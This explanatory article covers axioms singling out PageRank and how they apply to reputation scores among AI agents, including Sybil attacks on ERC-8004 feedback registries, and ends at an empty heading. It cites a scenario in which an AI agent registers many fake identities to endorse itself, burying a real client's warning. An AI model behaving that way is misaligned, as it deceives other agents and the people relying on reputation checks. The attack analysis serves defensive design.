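# Axioms for trust propagation among AI agents: can a PageRank-style reputation score be both unique and Sybil-resistant?

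## Reputation scores among AI agents and the problem of fake identities

A reputation score is a number that summarizes what others have reported about someone's past conduct, so that a stranger can decide whether to deal with them. In trust propagation, a report counts for more when the party making it also has a good reputation, so trust passes along chains of reports. The best-known rule of this kind is PageRank, which Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues devised in the 1990s to rank web pages by the links between them. Similar rules have since been applied to AI agents, which are programs that plan tasks, use tools and increasingly make purchases for a person or a firm. Most of these agents are built around a large language model.

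*Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) proves that PageRank is the only scoring rule that satisfies six simple axioms, which are properties a rule must have on every network. Anyone who accepts all six axioms must therefore accept PageRank. This uniqueness theorem offers no protection against an owner who creates fake agents to vouch for their original one, and the paper notes that changing links can raise a page's PageRank. Whether any set of axioms could both single out one rule and make fake agents useless is a harder question, and the answer depends on what the owner hopes to gain.

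### Why agents need reports from others

An agent that needs a data feed or computing time will often have to buy it from a provider it has never dealt with. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, contrast this with older file-sharing networks. Users of those networks looked up a file by a known identifier and only had to find who had it, but somebody who wants a data set analysed and written up has to find a collaborator that understands the task and can be relied on to do it.

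An agent usually has too little experience of its own to settle this. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied payments made through x402, a protocol by which software pays for web services request by request, and found that 51.1% of buyer–provider pairs shared only one payment. They also describe the limits of the alternatives to reputation. Human curators cannot keep up with the number of services on offer. An identity credential establishes who an agent is but provides little information about the quality of its work. An independent evaluator can hold the money until the work passes inspection, but minimum charges of around a dollar are impractical when the typical payment is a cent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) is more optimistic about credentials and suggests digital counterparts of licences and certificates as a machine-readable form of reputation. However, someone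 still has to issue them, and the issuer needs a source of information about the agent's conduct.

Agents that have already dealt with a provider can report on it. Their reports inform the next buyer and also discourage cheating, because a provider that expects future buyers to read them risks losing business if it cheats. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a good record as capital that attracts business. At each moment the agent can work honestly and keep the capital, or cheat once, take part of the value that clients have entrusted to it, and start again from a penalised position. Reputation keeps the agent honest only if the business it would lose, plus the direct cost of recovery, outweighs the one-off gain. If a new identity costs next to nothing and a credible record can be rebuilt quickly, the threat of a bad reputation does little to deter cheating.

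### The report graph

Reputation scores can be computed from agents' judgements once these are put in a common form. A *report* is an arrow from the agent that makes a judgement to the agent it concerns, and it records a positive judgement, a service received or a payment. The agents and their reports form the *report graph*. An agent may report on another several times, and its outdegree is the total number of reports it makes.

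The designer of a reputation score must choose what counts as an arrow. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, treat every payment as an endorsement because spending money reveals the buyer's preference. Payment records also exist already, while ratings depend on someone writing them. But a buyer may regret a purchase, and Shi and Joo point out that many transactions pass through intermediaries, such as currency issuers and trading routers, which receive arrows even though nobody chose them on merit. A graph made only of positive reports also cannot record complaints, so a buyer who got nothing for its money can only withhold an arrow.

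The most developed public example is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains (public ledgers that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can rewrite them). De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a pointer to a file that describes its services.
- The Reputation Registry holds feedback. Each record names the client's address and the agent it concerns, and carries a numerical value, with optional tags for what the number measures and an optional pointer to evidence.
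- The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work.

The first ERC-8004 contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026, though *AgentValve* (2026), a scheme for authorising agents' payments, still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard that October. Early drafts required an agent to authorise a client's feedback in advance, but the version in use dropped that requirement. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that any address other than those of an agent's owner or operator may now rate the agent, without showing that the two ever did business.

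There is also no official score. The contract can average the records a reader selects, but the reader has to choose those records and any better rule than an average. If we treat each favourable record as an arrow from client to agent, the registry provides a report graph but doesn't specify how to turn it into scores.

### PageRank on a report graph

PageRank fills that gap with one equation for each agent v:

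PR(v) = a · (sum over reports u to v of PR(u) / outdegree(u)) + b(v)

The last term, b(v), is the agent's *starting trust*, the weight it has before any reports are counted. Was and Skibski call it the node weight. The *decay factor* a is at least 0 and below 1, commonly 0.85 or 0.9. Each agent u splits its score equally among the reports it makes, so an agent that makes ten reports passes on a tenth of its score through each. The score of v is the sum of the shares it receives, multiplied by a, plus its starting trust.

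The definition has exactly one solution, even though v's score depends on scores that may in turn depend on v's. A contribution passed along k reports shrinks by a factor of a^k, so even trust that goes round in a loop adds up to a finite amount.

PageRank scores can also be interpreted through a random walk. The walk starts at an agent chosen with probability proportional to its starting trust. At each step it stops with probability 1 − a; otherwise it follows one of the current agent's reports, chosen at random, to the next agent. If there are no reports to follow, it ends there. An agent's PageRank is the expected number of visits the walk makes to it, multiplied by the total starting trust in the graph. Repeat visits count, so a walk that returns to an agent three times after its first visit contributes four. In the original account, a web surfer gets bored and jumps to a new page. Was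 and Skibski prefer a version in which the surfer stops instead, because walks without jumps are easier to analyse.

Take a graph with three agents, s, h and v, and a = 0.85. Agent s is a *seed*, that is, an agent with positive starting trust because somebody trusts it on outside grounds, such as an audit or a long acquaintance. Its starting trust is 1 and everybody else's is 0. There are three reports: s to h, s to v, and v to h. Nobody reports on s, so its score is just its starting trust, 1. It makes two reports and passes half of its score along each, which gives

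PR(v) = 0.85 · 1/2 = 0.425.

Agent v makes a single report and passes its whole score along it, so

PR(h) = 0.85 · (1/2 + 0.425) = 0.786.

Every walk begins at s and visits it once. A walk reaches v with probability 0.425. It reaches h directly with probability 0.425 and through v with probability 0.425 · 0.85, or about 0.361, for a total of 0.786. The ranking is therefore s, then h, then v. Agent v will later become the attacker.

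The scores depend heavily on starting trust. If all three agents have a starting trust of 1 and the reports are unchanged, the scores become 1 for s, 1.425 for v and 2.636 for h, so the former seed, s, ranks last. Shi and Joo set starting trust from outside evidence such as trading history, and give 0 to addresses for which they have no such evidence. Another option is to make the asking agent the only seed. This produces a *personalised score*, computed from that agent's viewpoint, so two agents may see different scores for the same provider.

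### Fake identities

All of this assumes that different agents in the graph are different parties. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) distinguished entities, the actual participants in a network, from identities, the names under which they appear to one another. It gave the name *Sybil attack* to one entity forging multiple identities. A fake identity, or Sybil, is an extra identity that somebody already in the system creates and controls.

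Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions no large network can meet. One defence he considers is to make each newcomer solve a computational puzzle, to prove that a separate machine stands behind it. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the tests are not simultaneous, it can pass as any number, because the same machine is free again after each test.

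Vouching does not prevent fake identities either. Suppose a participant accepts any newcomer vouched for by q identities it has already accepted. Once q dishonest participants have been accepted, they can vouch for any number of fake identities. Fewer than q can do the same if they have enough computing power to pose as q participants. This applies directly to trust propagation, which is a numerical form of vouching.

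Douceur, writing about file storage and shared computation, opens his paper with Judith Donath's remark that a person can have as many electronic personas as they have time and energy to create. Time and energy hardly limit software agents. An identity can be as little as the fingerprint of a cryptographic key, which a computer generates in an instant, and Gatta and colleagues note that running and coordinating many identities can also be automated. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found 446 transactions that together registered 15,607 agents, nearly half of all those on that chain, with up to 182 in a single transaction. Bulk registration need not be dishonest, since a developer may simply be reserving names, but it shows how easily identities can be created.

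*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a case in which an agent comes up with the strategy on its own. The agent has been told to raise its reputation, or has simply found that a better one would help, so it registers many identities that endorse it. Another agent, assigned to vet it, proceeds because of these endorsements, and a warning from a real client is lost among them.

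ERC-8004 again provides a measured price. Ramji and colleagues, citing Xiong and colleagues, report that manipulating a median reputation costs $0.0027. They also cite them for the claim that the registry holds fewer than 4,000 ratings, but this is a mistake. Xiong and colleagues collected all records on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and counted 155,300 pieces of feedback: 3,058 on Ethereum, 29,444 on BNB Smart Chain and 122,798 on Base. The figure under 4,000 is the number of reviewers, which is 3,767 when the counts for the three chains are added up. Still, only 76 addresses wrote all the feedback on BNB Smart Chain, and on each chain at least 98.7% of records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

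The $0.0027 is correct, but narrower than it sounds. It is the median fee for entering one feedback record on Base. Suppose that buyers trust agents whose ratings average 90 or more out of 100. An agent with n ratings that average m, somewhere below 90, then needs

k = n · (90 − m) / (100 − 90)

additional perfect ratings, rounded up. With two ratings that average 85, one more is enough. Xiong and colleagues worked this out for agents with ratings on a 0–100 scale and found that the median agent needed exactly one on every chain, at a cost of $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments, or 259 times the cost of the attack.

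The figure of $0.0027 is the price of moving a plain average, in which a rating from an address created a minute ago counts as much as any other. In PageRank with seeds, however, a newcomer with no starting trust and no reports in its favour has a score of 0 and passes on 0, so praise from a thousand such newcomers would leave v's score at 0.425. An attacker would have to use them in some other way, and the $0.0027 figure doesn't show what that would cost.

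It is harder to establish how much of the existing feedback is fake. Xiong and colleagues traced the address that first funded each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers whose money came from a common source. This flagged about 74% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base. Without their feedback, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents on these chains, respectively, would have no ratings. A common source of funds suggests that reviews are fake but doesn't prove it, because unrelated customers of the same currency exchange can also share a source. However, the largest groups also reused the same scores and tags for different agents, which independent customers would not do.

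One response is to supply the authority missing from the systems Douceur studied. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for persistent identities in a central market directory, along with Sybil-resistant reputation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying every agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents share one. The alternative is to admit fake identities but choose a scoring rule under which they achieve nothing. Douceur's result leaves this possible because it concerns whether a system can exclude fake identities, not how they can affect a score once admitted.

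### What an attacker may want

We need to define what it means for fake identities to "achieve nothing." *MeritRank* (2022), a proposal for reputation scores that tolerate some manipulation, describes a Sybil attack as adding new identities and reports to a graph G, which turns it into another graph G′. The attacker controls the reports made by all its identities, including its original one, but cannot make honest agents report anything. The attack's success can be defined in at least three ways, depending on how others use the scores.

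If buyers hire any agent whose score is above a fixed threshold, the attacker wants a *higher score for one identity*. In the example, v scores 0.425, so it gets no work when the threshold is 0.5. A modest rise to above 0.5 would get it hired, regardless of h's score.

If buyers hire whichever agent ranks highest, the attacker wants a *higher rank*. This differs from wanting a higher score, because an agent can also rise in rank by lowering another agent's score. Suppose v withdraws its report on h. Its own score stays at 0.425, but h loses the trust it received through v and falls from 0.786 to 0.425. The two are now tied, and a buyer that breaks ties at random will send v half of the work, even though v used no fake identities. A higher score, on the other hand, may not improve v's rank. If v raised its score to 0.7 while h stayed at 0.786, v would still rank below h.

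The third aim is a larger *group total*, the sum of the scores of all the identities one attacker controls. This total matters when money or votes are distributed in proportion to score. Three identities with scores of 0.2 each total 0.6, more than v's original 0.425, even though each scores lower than v did. MeritRank, which deals with such rewards, accepts that an attack may bring some gain and calls a rule Sybil-tolerant if the gain, relative to the reputation the attacker earned by honest work, stays below a fixed constant.

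The standard definitions of the first two aims come from *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005). Let F be the scoring rule, v the attacker, and i any identity the attacker controls after the attack, including v.

A rule is *value-Sybil-proof* if an attacker cannot use fake identities to give any of its identities a higher score than the attacker had before. In symbols, F(i) in G′ never exceeds F(v) in G.

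A rule F is *rank-Sybil-proof* if an attacker cannot use fake identities to move any of its identities above an agent that originally ranked above the attacker. Formally, if an honest agent u has a higher score than the attacker v in the original graph G, so that F(u) > F(v), then F(i) ≤ F(u) in the graph G′ after the attack, for every identity i that the attacker controls.

Both conditions must hold for every report graph, every attacker and any number of fake identities, so they are axioms in the same sense as the six that characterise PageRank. Neither implies the other. A rule can prevent an attacker from raising its own score but still let it push a rival's score below its own. Conversely, a rule under which every fake identity raised all scores by the same amount would preserve the ranking but fail the condition on values. Neither condition limits the total score of a group of identities,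 as the three identities at 0.2 show.

The two conditions are also easy to satisfy without other axioms. If every agent gets a score of 1 regardless of the reports, no attacker can raise a score or overtake anyone. Ramji and colleagues likewise observe that a constant rating is tamper-proof but gives a buyer no information. Sybil-proofness is therefore useful only when combined with axioms that require scores to respond to the reports.

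## The axioms that single out PageRank

PageRank is the only rule that satisfies all six axioms of Was and Skibski, even though none of them requires a favourable report to raise anyone's score. Five of the axioms describe a change to the report graph and specify whose scores must stay the same. The sixth fixes the score of an agent with no reports.

The axioms apply to rules that take any report graph with any non-negative starting trust and give every agent a score of 0 or more. F(x; G) is the score that rule F gives agent x in graph G, where G includes every agent's starting trust. An agent is *isolated* if it makes no reports and receives none.

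### The six axioms

*Node Deletion* concerns bystanders. If u is isolated and G′ is the graph without u, then

F(x; G′) = F(x; G) for every agent x other than u.

If an agent with a starting trust of 5 and no reports joins s, h and v from the earlier example, their scores remain 1, 0.786 and 0.425. Rescaling PageRank scores to add up to 1 would break this axiom, because the newcomer would reduce everyone else's share. The theorem is therefore about unscaled scores.

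For *Edge Deletion*, call an agent a successor of u if a chain of one or more reports leads to it from u. Let G′ be the graph after u withdraws one of its reports. Then

F(x; G′) = F(x; G) for every agent x that is not a successor of u.

In the example, v's only successor is h, so v's score stayed at 0.425 when v withdrew its report on h. If a chain of reports leads from an agent back to itself, the agent is its own successor, and its reports may affect its own score. Together, Node Deletion and Edge Deletion make an agent's score depend only on the part of the graph that has chains of reports leading to that agent.

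Under *Edge Multiplication*, an agent u repeats its entire list of reports, adding k further copies of each, and

F(x; G′) = F(x; G) for every agent x.

If s makes 1,000 reports on h and 1,000 on v instead of one on each, both still receive half of what s passes on. The axiom does not apply if s repeats only its report on h, since that changes the proportions. Was and Skibski use this axiom to show how a list of axioms can rule out an application. Several researchers have ranked tennis players by PageRank, with an arrow from the loser of each match to the winner. Under this axiom, the top player would still come first if each of that player's defeats were counted 1,000 times.

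*Edge Swap* compares two agents, u and w, that have the same score under F and make the same number of reports. Agent u has reported on u′, and w on w′. If they trade targets, so that u reports on w′ and w on u′, then again

F(x; G′) = F(x; G) for every agent x.

The weight of a report may depend on the reporting agent's score and on how many reports it makes, but not on how it got that score. Suppose agent p has a starting trust of 1 and nobody has reported on it, so its score is 1. Agent q also scores 1, but only 0.15 of that is starting trust. The other 0.85 comes from a report by r, whose starting trust is 1. If p reports on x and q reports on y, x and y both score 0.85. If p and q then swap targets, no score changes.

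*Node Redirect* is about merging. Two agents are out-twins if they make exactly the same reports, repeats included. To merge u into its out-twin w, delete u along with the reports it made, redirect to w the reports that others made on u, and add u's starting trust to w's. In the resulting graph G′,

F(w; G′) = F(u; G) + F(w; G), and F(x; G′) = F(x; G) for every other agent x.

Suppose a seed with a starting trust of 1 reports on u and w, which each report only on x. With a = 0.85, u and w score 0.425 each and x scores 0.7225. Merging u into w gives the seed two reports on w, which then scores 0.85, and x still scores 0.7225.

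*Baseline* sets the scale. If u is isolated, then F(u; G) = b(u), so the bystander with a starting trust of 5 scores 5.

The theorem is that a scoring rule satisfies these six axioms if and only if it is PageRank with some decay factor a, where 0 ≤ a < 1. The simpler rule of counting the reports an agent receives satisfies Node Deletion, Edge Deletion and Edge Swap but none of the other three.

### Why PageRank satisfies the axioms

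Most of this half of the proof follows from the random walk, where an agent's PageRank equals its expected number of visits times the total starting trust.

A walk that visits an isolated agent visits no one else. Removing that agent raises the probability of starting at each other agent but lowers the total starting trust by the same factor, so the product of the two stays the same. Edge Deletion holds because a walk that arrives at x cannot have passed through u unless x is a successor of u. Repeating all of u's reports does not change the odds of each next step. The rest of a walk does not depend on which of two out-twins it is visiting, so we can pool their visits.

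For Edge Swap, Was and Skibski use the PageRank equations instead. The scores from before the swap still solve the equations of the new graph, and those equations have only one solution, so the swap doesn't change the scores. Baseline is the PageRank equation for an agent that nobody has reported on.

### Why no other rule does

The harder half of the proof shows that any rule F satisfying the axioms must agree with PageRank on larger and larger classes of graphs. The Baseline axiom is used only at the end.

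The first step is to prove *Locality*, which says that if a graph has two parts with no reports between them, the score of an agent v depends only on the part that contains v. Nobody in the other part has v as a successor, so by Edge Deletion we can remove all the reports there without changing v's score. The agents in that part are then isolated, so we can remove them too by Node Deletion. Locality lets the proof add an auxiliary graph beside the one under study and remove it later.

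Next come agents that nobody has reported on. Take two isolated agents with starting trust x and y. They make the same reports, namely none, so they are out-twins. Node Redirect merges them into one agent with starting trust x + y, whose score is the sum of theirs. Setting one of the two amounts to 0 shows that an isolated agent without starting trust scores 0, and that isolated agents with equal starting trust score the same. The score is thus a function f of starting trust alone, and

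f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Scores are never negative, and the only additive functions that are never negative have the form f(x) = c · x for some constant c ≥ 0. The same formula applies to an agent v that makes reports but receives none. Such an agent is not its own successor, so by Edge Deletion, removing its reports leaves it isolated without changing its score, which must therefore be c · b(v). No axiom on the list requires a rule to ignore agents' names, but this step shows that the axioms together require it for isolated agents, and the finished theorem shows the same for all agents.

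Now let u, with starting trust x, make a single report on v, which has no starting trust. We add a second pair in which u′, with starting trust y, makes a single report on v′, which also has no starting trust. Agents v and v′ make no reports, so we can merge them. Now u and u′ each make a single report on the same agent, so we can merge them too. This leaves one pair, in which the reporting agent has starting trust x + y and the other agent's score is the sum of the scores of v and v′. The score of v is therefore additive in x, and by the same argument as before it equals d · x for some constant d.

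If c is 0, Edge Swap forces d to be 0 too, and the rule gives everyone a score of 0. Otherwise we can write d = a · c, so one report passes on a fixed share a of its maker's score. To keep the formulas short, we set c = 1 from here on.

Was and Skibski then have to show that a is below 1, and they do it with an agent that praises itself:

1. Let v have a starting trust of 1 and make one report, on itself. Its score under F is some number y.
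2. Beside it, set an agent u with starting trust y that makes one report, on an agent w with no starting trust. Nobody has reported on u, so u also scores y.
3. Since u and v have equal scores and one report each, Edge Swap lets them trade targets. Now u reports on v, v reports on w, and v still scores y.
4. But v no longer reports on itself. Its score now consists of its starting trust, 1, and the share a · y that it receives from u.

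This gives y = 1 + a · y, so a = 1 − 1/y, which is below 1. For example, when a is 0.85, y is about 6.67. If a were 1, no number y would satisfy the equation, so a rule that passed trust on undiminished could not give this agent a score.

An agent that makes several reports must split its share equally. Suppose s has a starting trust of 1 and makes the only two reports, one on h and one on v. We can replace s with two out-twins that each have a starting trust of 1/2 and report on both h and v. This is Node Redirect in reverse, so h and v keep their scores. The twins have equal scores and two reports each, so by Edge Swap one can trade its report on v for the other's report on h. One twin then reports twice on h and the other twice on v. Edge Multiplication reduces each double report to a single one. That leaves two separate pairs, in which h and v receive a/2 each, or 0.425 when a = 0.85.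 With k reports, the same procedure needs k twins, and each report carries a share of a/k. The proof uses Edge Multiplication only in this step.

The previous step covered agents that pass on only their own starting trust. In a graph without cycles, an agent u may instead have earned its score x from reports. Suppose u makes k reports, one of which is the only report on v, and v has no starting trust. Let w be a new agent added to the graph, with starting trust x and k reports on other new agents. Since u and w have the same score and make the same number of reports, u can swap its report on v for one of w's without changing v's score. The only report on v now comes from w, whose score is all starting trust, so by the previous step v's score is a · x/k. An agent with an earned score therefore passes on exactly as much trust as one with the same amount of starting trust.

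If several agents have reported on v, the proof first removes v's own reports, which cannot affect v's score in a graph without cycles. It then treats v as a merger of out-twins, one of which holds v's starting trust while each of the others receives a single report. By Node Redirect, v's score is the sum of theirs, which is the right-hand side of the PageRank equation. For h in the earlier example, the scores being added are 0.425 from s and 0.361 from v. The proof starts with agents that nobody has reported on and follows the reports forward, so it has already determined the scores of v's reporters when it reaches v.

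That order fails when reports form a cycle, because there is no agent to start from. Was and Skibski open the cycles one at a time. Was's doctoral thesis, *Axiomatization of the Walk-Based Centrality Measures* (2022), gives a neater version of the argument. A small graph can illustrate it, in which agents p and q report on each other, and p has a starting trust of 1 while q has none. With a = 0.85, PageRank gives p a score of 3.604 and q a score of 3.063.

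1. Set beside them an agent r with a starting trust of 3.604 that reports on an agent t with none. By Locality, this changes nothing for p and q.
2. Under PageRank, p and r have equal scores and one report each. Let them trade targets, so that p reports on t and r on q. PageRank satisfies Edge Swap, so every agent's PageRank stays the same.
3. The new graph has no cycle, so F agrees with PageRank on it. In particular, F gives p and r the same score.
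4. Edge Swap therefore applies to F as well. Let p and r trade back, which restores the cycle without changing any score under F.

So F agrees with PageRank on the original graph too. The detour through the graph without the cycle is necessary because it shows that F gives the two agents equal scores, which we must know before we can apply Edge Swap. In larger graphs, each round removes at least one cycle, and the argument repeats until none remain.

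At this point F equals PageRank multiplied by the constant c. Baseline makes c equal to 1, which completes the proof.

### Why the list cannot be shorter

Was and Skibski also prove that none of the six axioms follows from the other five. For each axiom, they give a rule that breaks only that axiom and a small graph on which it does so. In the table, a is 0.85 unless the rule uses a different value, and agents have no starting trust unless the table gives them some.

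| Axiom that fails | Rule that satisfies the other five | Graph on which the axiom fails |
|---|---|---|
| Node Deletion | PageRank with a = 1/(2 + total starting trust) | u (trust 1) reports on v, and w (trust 1) is isolated. v scores 1/4, but 1/3 after w leaves. |
| Edge Deletion | PageRank, but agents that make no reports get double credit for those they receive | u (trust 1) reports on v, and v on w. v scores 0.85, but 1.7 after it withdraws its report. |
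| Edge Multiplication | PageRank, but each agent divides its score by its number of reports plus one | u (trust 1) reports on v. v scores 0.425, but 0.567 after u repeats the report. |
| Edge Swap | Starting trust, plus an equal share of each reporter's starting trust | u (trust 1) reports on v, and v on w. u and v score 1 and w scores 0. After u and v trade targets, w scores 1. |
| Node Redirect | Starting trust, plus 1 divided by the reporter's number of reports, for each report received | u and w each report on v. v scores 2, but 1 after u and w merge. |
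| Baseline | Twice PageRank | An isolated agent with trust 1 scores 2. |

The rules for Edge Swap and Node Redirect show that these two axioms are responsible for trust propagation. Without Edge Swap, a rule may pass trust along one report and then stop, so that only the recommendations of seeds count. Without Node Redirect, a rule may ignore the reporter's score and let an agent with a score of 0 contribute as much as a seed. The rule for Node Deletion gives the right form of score on each graph, but its decay factor depends on the total starting trust, so trust travels less far when an unconnected agent with starting trust joins.

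### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms determine the form of the PageRank equation but neither of the two inputs that a designer has to supply.

The six axioms allow any decay factor a from 0 up to but not including 1, so "unique" here means unique up to the choice of a. The score in one small graph determines a. If agent u has a starting trust of 1 and makes one report, on an agent with no starting trust, then that second agent's score is a. Two rules that satisfy the axioms and agree on this graph agree on every other graph.

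The choice of decay factor a can change the ranking, as Pretto showed in a 2002 study that Was and Skibski cite. Suppose a seed with a starting trust of 1 reports on three agents, x, p and q, and p and q both report on y. Then x scores a/3 and y scores 2a²/3, so y ranks above x if a is greater than 1/2 and below it if a is smaller. At a = 0.85 the scores are 0.283 for x and 0.482 for y; at a = 0.4 they are 0.133 and 0.107. A high decay factor favours an agent with more support at a distance, a low one favours an agent close to the seed, and the axioms give no basis for choosing between them.

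In the extreme case, a = 0, every agent's score is its starting trust and the reports have no effect. This rule satisfies Baseline, and it satisfies the other five axioms because they only restrict how scores may change. If new identities get no starting trust, the rule is also trivially value-Sybil-proof and rank-Sybil-proof because it ignores reports, as does a rule that gives everyone a score of 1. The six axioms are therefore compatible with Sybil-proofness. The real question is whether any rule with a above 0 can satisfy the axioms and be Sybil-proof.

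The axioms constrain how scores depend on the other input, starting trust, but let the designer decide how to distribute it. Because the PageRank equations are linear, an agent's score is the sum of the scores it would get from each agent's starting trust alone. For example, when every agent had a starting trust of 1, h's score of 2.636 consisted of 0.786 from s's starting trust, 0.85 from v's and 1 from its own. Two designers who accept all six axioms and choose the same decay factor can therefore still rank the same agents differently if they distribute starting trust differently.

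This freedom allows personalised scores, but it also means the theorem does not determine how much starting trust a new identity should get.

### Earlier and later axiomatisations

The approach comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of many voters. In the classical setting, voters rank a separate set of alternatives. Tennenholtz, in *Ranking, Trust, and Recommendation Systems*, describes ranking systems as the case where the voters are also the alternatives, as when web pages vote for one another through links.

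In 2005 he and Alon Altman published a paper called *Ranking Systems: The PageRank Axioms*. Its title suggests that PageRank had its axioms fifteen years before the theorem of Was and Skibski, but the 2005 result is about a simpler rule:

score(v) = sum over reports u to v of score(u) / outdegree(u)

This rule has neither a decay factor nor starting trust. Its names include simplified PageRank, Katz prestige and, in Was's work, the Seeley index. Its usual definition requires a strongly connected graph, in which a chain of reports leads from every agent to every other. Even then, the equations determine the scores only up to a common factor. The example with s, h and v is not strongly connected, and the equations force every score in it to be 0 because nobody has reported on s, so s has nothing to pass on. Any newcomer without reports in its favour would also take the graph outside the rule's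 domain.

Altman and Tennenholtz also characterised only the order of the agents, not their scores. Full PageRank satisfies just two of their five axioms, according to Was and Skibski. These are Isomorphism, under which renaming the agents does not affect the ranking, and Collapsing, a counterpart of Node Redirect for rankings.

The three remaining axioms fail because of decay. Vote by Committee requires that the ranking of existing agents stay the same when an agent replaces its reports with reports on a committee of new agents, each of which makes the original reports. In PageRank, the extra step multiplies the score passed on by a again. If the agent has a starting trust of 1 and its only report is on v, the committee lowers v's score from 0.85 to 0.7225. The Proxy axiom, which removes certain intermediaries, fails for the same reason. Self Edge requires that an agent can add a report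 on itself without changing how the others rank among themselves. In the simplified rule, the agent's own score rises just enough to offset the share it now keeps. With decay, the rise is too small. In the same two-agent example, v's score falls from 0.85 to 0.739, which may put it behind another agent.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij had obtained a related result a year earlier, in *The Measurement of Intellectual Influence* (2004). Their measure ranks scientific journals by citations and equals the simplified PageRank score divided by the number of articles a journal has published. Of their four axioms, full PageRank satisfies only the one that corresponds to Edge Multiplication. One of the axioms it fails requires that if every journal splits into identical copies, each copy keeps the score of the original, whereas PageRank divides that score among the copies.

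These differences matter when someone cites "the PageRank axioms" in an argument about reputation, because the 2004 and 2005 results do not cover rules with seeds, and PageRank as designers use it violates most of their axioms.

*Axiomatization of the PageRank Centrality* (Was and Skibski, 2018) gave the first characterisation of the full PageRank rule, using five axioms for graphs in which reports can have different weights. Three of these closely resemble parts of the later list. Foreseeability makes an agent's score depend only on its predecessors and their reports, Outgoing Homogeneity is Edge Multiplication for weighted reports, and Dummy Node is Baseline. A fourth axiom, Merging, allows two agents that report on different targets to be merged, provided that their scores are in the same ratio as their total report weights.

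The fifth axiom, Monotonicity, has no counterpart among the six later ones. It requires that a new report from an agent with a positive score raise the score of the agent it concerns. This rules out a = 0, so the 2018 theorem leaves only decay factors strictly between 0 and 1. Anyone who adopts the six later axioms and wants reports to affect scores can add Monotonicity as a seventh, which removes only the degenerate case a = 0.

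Three years later, Was and Skibski (2021), in *An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities*, placed PageRank among its relatives. Besides simplified PageRank, these are eigenvector centrality and Katz centrality, in which an agent passes its whole score along every report instead of splitting it. All four rules share three axioms: Locality, Edge Deletion and Node Combination, which governs mergers. Two further choices then separate them:

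| | Baseline | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Edge Multiplication | PageRank | Simplified PageRank |
| Edge Compensation | Katz centrality | Eigenvector centrality |

Under Edge Compensation, multiplying the weight of an agent's reports on others by some factor, and dividing its starting trust and the weight of others' reports on it by the same factor, must divide the agent's score by that factor and leave all other scores unchanged. Cycle requires each agent in a ring with equally weighted reports to have a score equal to the ring's average starting trust. Of the four rules, only PageRank assigns scores on every report graph, which is an advantage in an open market where nobody controls who reports on whom.

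The table also shows that replacing a single axiom can change which measure the axioms single out. Replacing Edge Multiplication with Edge Compensation gives Katz centrality instead of PageRank. Was's thesis similarly replaces Edge Swap with an axiom called Lack of Self-Impact, which yields a rule that is harder to manipulate.

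## What each axiom would require of reports between AI agents

As a design rule for a market of AI agents, each axiom excludes a particular piece of information from the score. A designer should accept the axiom where that information is irrelevant or easy to forge, and reject it where buyers need the information.

### How many reports an agent makes

Under Edge Multiplication, only the proportions among an agent's reports count. Was and Skibski present this as protection against flooding, since creating a link takes no resources and a page should not gain influence by adding more of them. The same argument applies to agents wherever filing a report takes few or no resources. With a = 0.85, an agent with a score of 0.425 passes on at most 0.361 in total, even if it files a million reports. Repeating its report on an accomplice can give the accomplice a larger share of that total but cannot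 increase the total.

The drawback is that Edge Multiplication also ignores genuine volume. A buyer that has used a translation agent 10,000 times has no more influence than one that tried it once, if the two have equal scores and made no other reports. The tennis ranking goes wrong because a player's outgoing arrows are defeats, and the axiom ignores their number, which is evidence about that player. A market that drew an arrow from each agent that failed a task to the agent that finished it would have the same problem. Edge Multiplication is therefore the wrong rule wherever a report reflects badly on the agent that makes it.

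Payment volume is good evidence only if the money goes to someone the attacker doesn't control, which a report graph does not show. An attacker that pays its own second identity gets the money back and loses only the fee. The 66 million agent payments that Ramji and colleagues collected were worth $6.1 million, or about nine cents each, so an attacker can imitate a busy provider by circulating even a small budget between two identities.

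### Who the reporters are

Edge Swap makes reports from equally trusted agents interchangeable. Suppose three agents run by separate firms each report only on x, three copies of one program run by a single operator each report only on y, and all six have equal scores. If they trade targets pair by pair, x keeps its score even though its support now comes from one operator instead of three firms. But three firms that each found x reliable provide three pieces of evidence, while the copies may share a flaw or an instruction to praise y.

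Many agents share an owner. Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of registered agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

It is less clear that agents built on related models favour one another. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) had language models judge each other's answers and combined the judgements with EigenTrust, a relative of PageRank designed for file-sharing networks. Claude 4 Sonnet's rating rose from 1530 to 1543 when Claude 3.5 Haiku joined the panel, but Haiku's fell from 1427 to 1420 when Sonnet joined. These small changes in opposite directions give little reason to discount reports between models from the same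 family.

Edge Swap is acceptable when a reporter's score already reflects everything the designer knows about that reporter. A designer who also knows which agents share an owner can give up the axiom and discount those agents' reports, or keep the axiom and give each owner a single amount of starting trust to divide among its agents. The second method preserves the uniqueness theorem but doesn't limit the trust those agents later receive through reports. Both methods depend on ownership records that an attacker will try to falsify.

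### Identical copies

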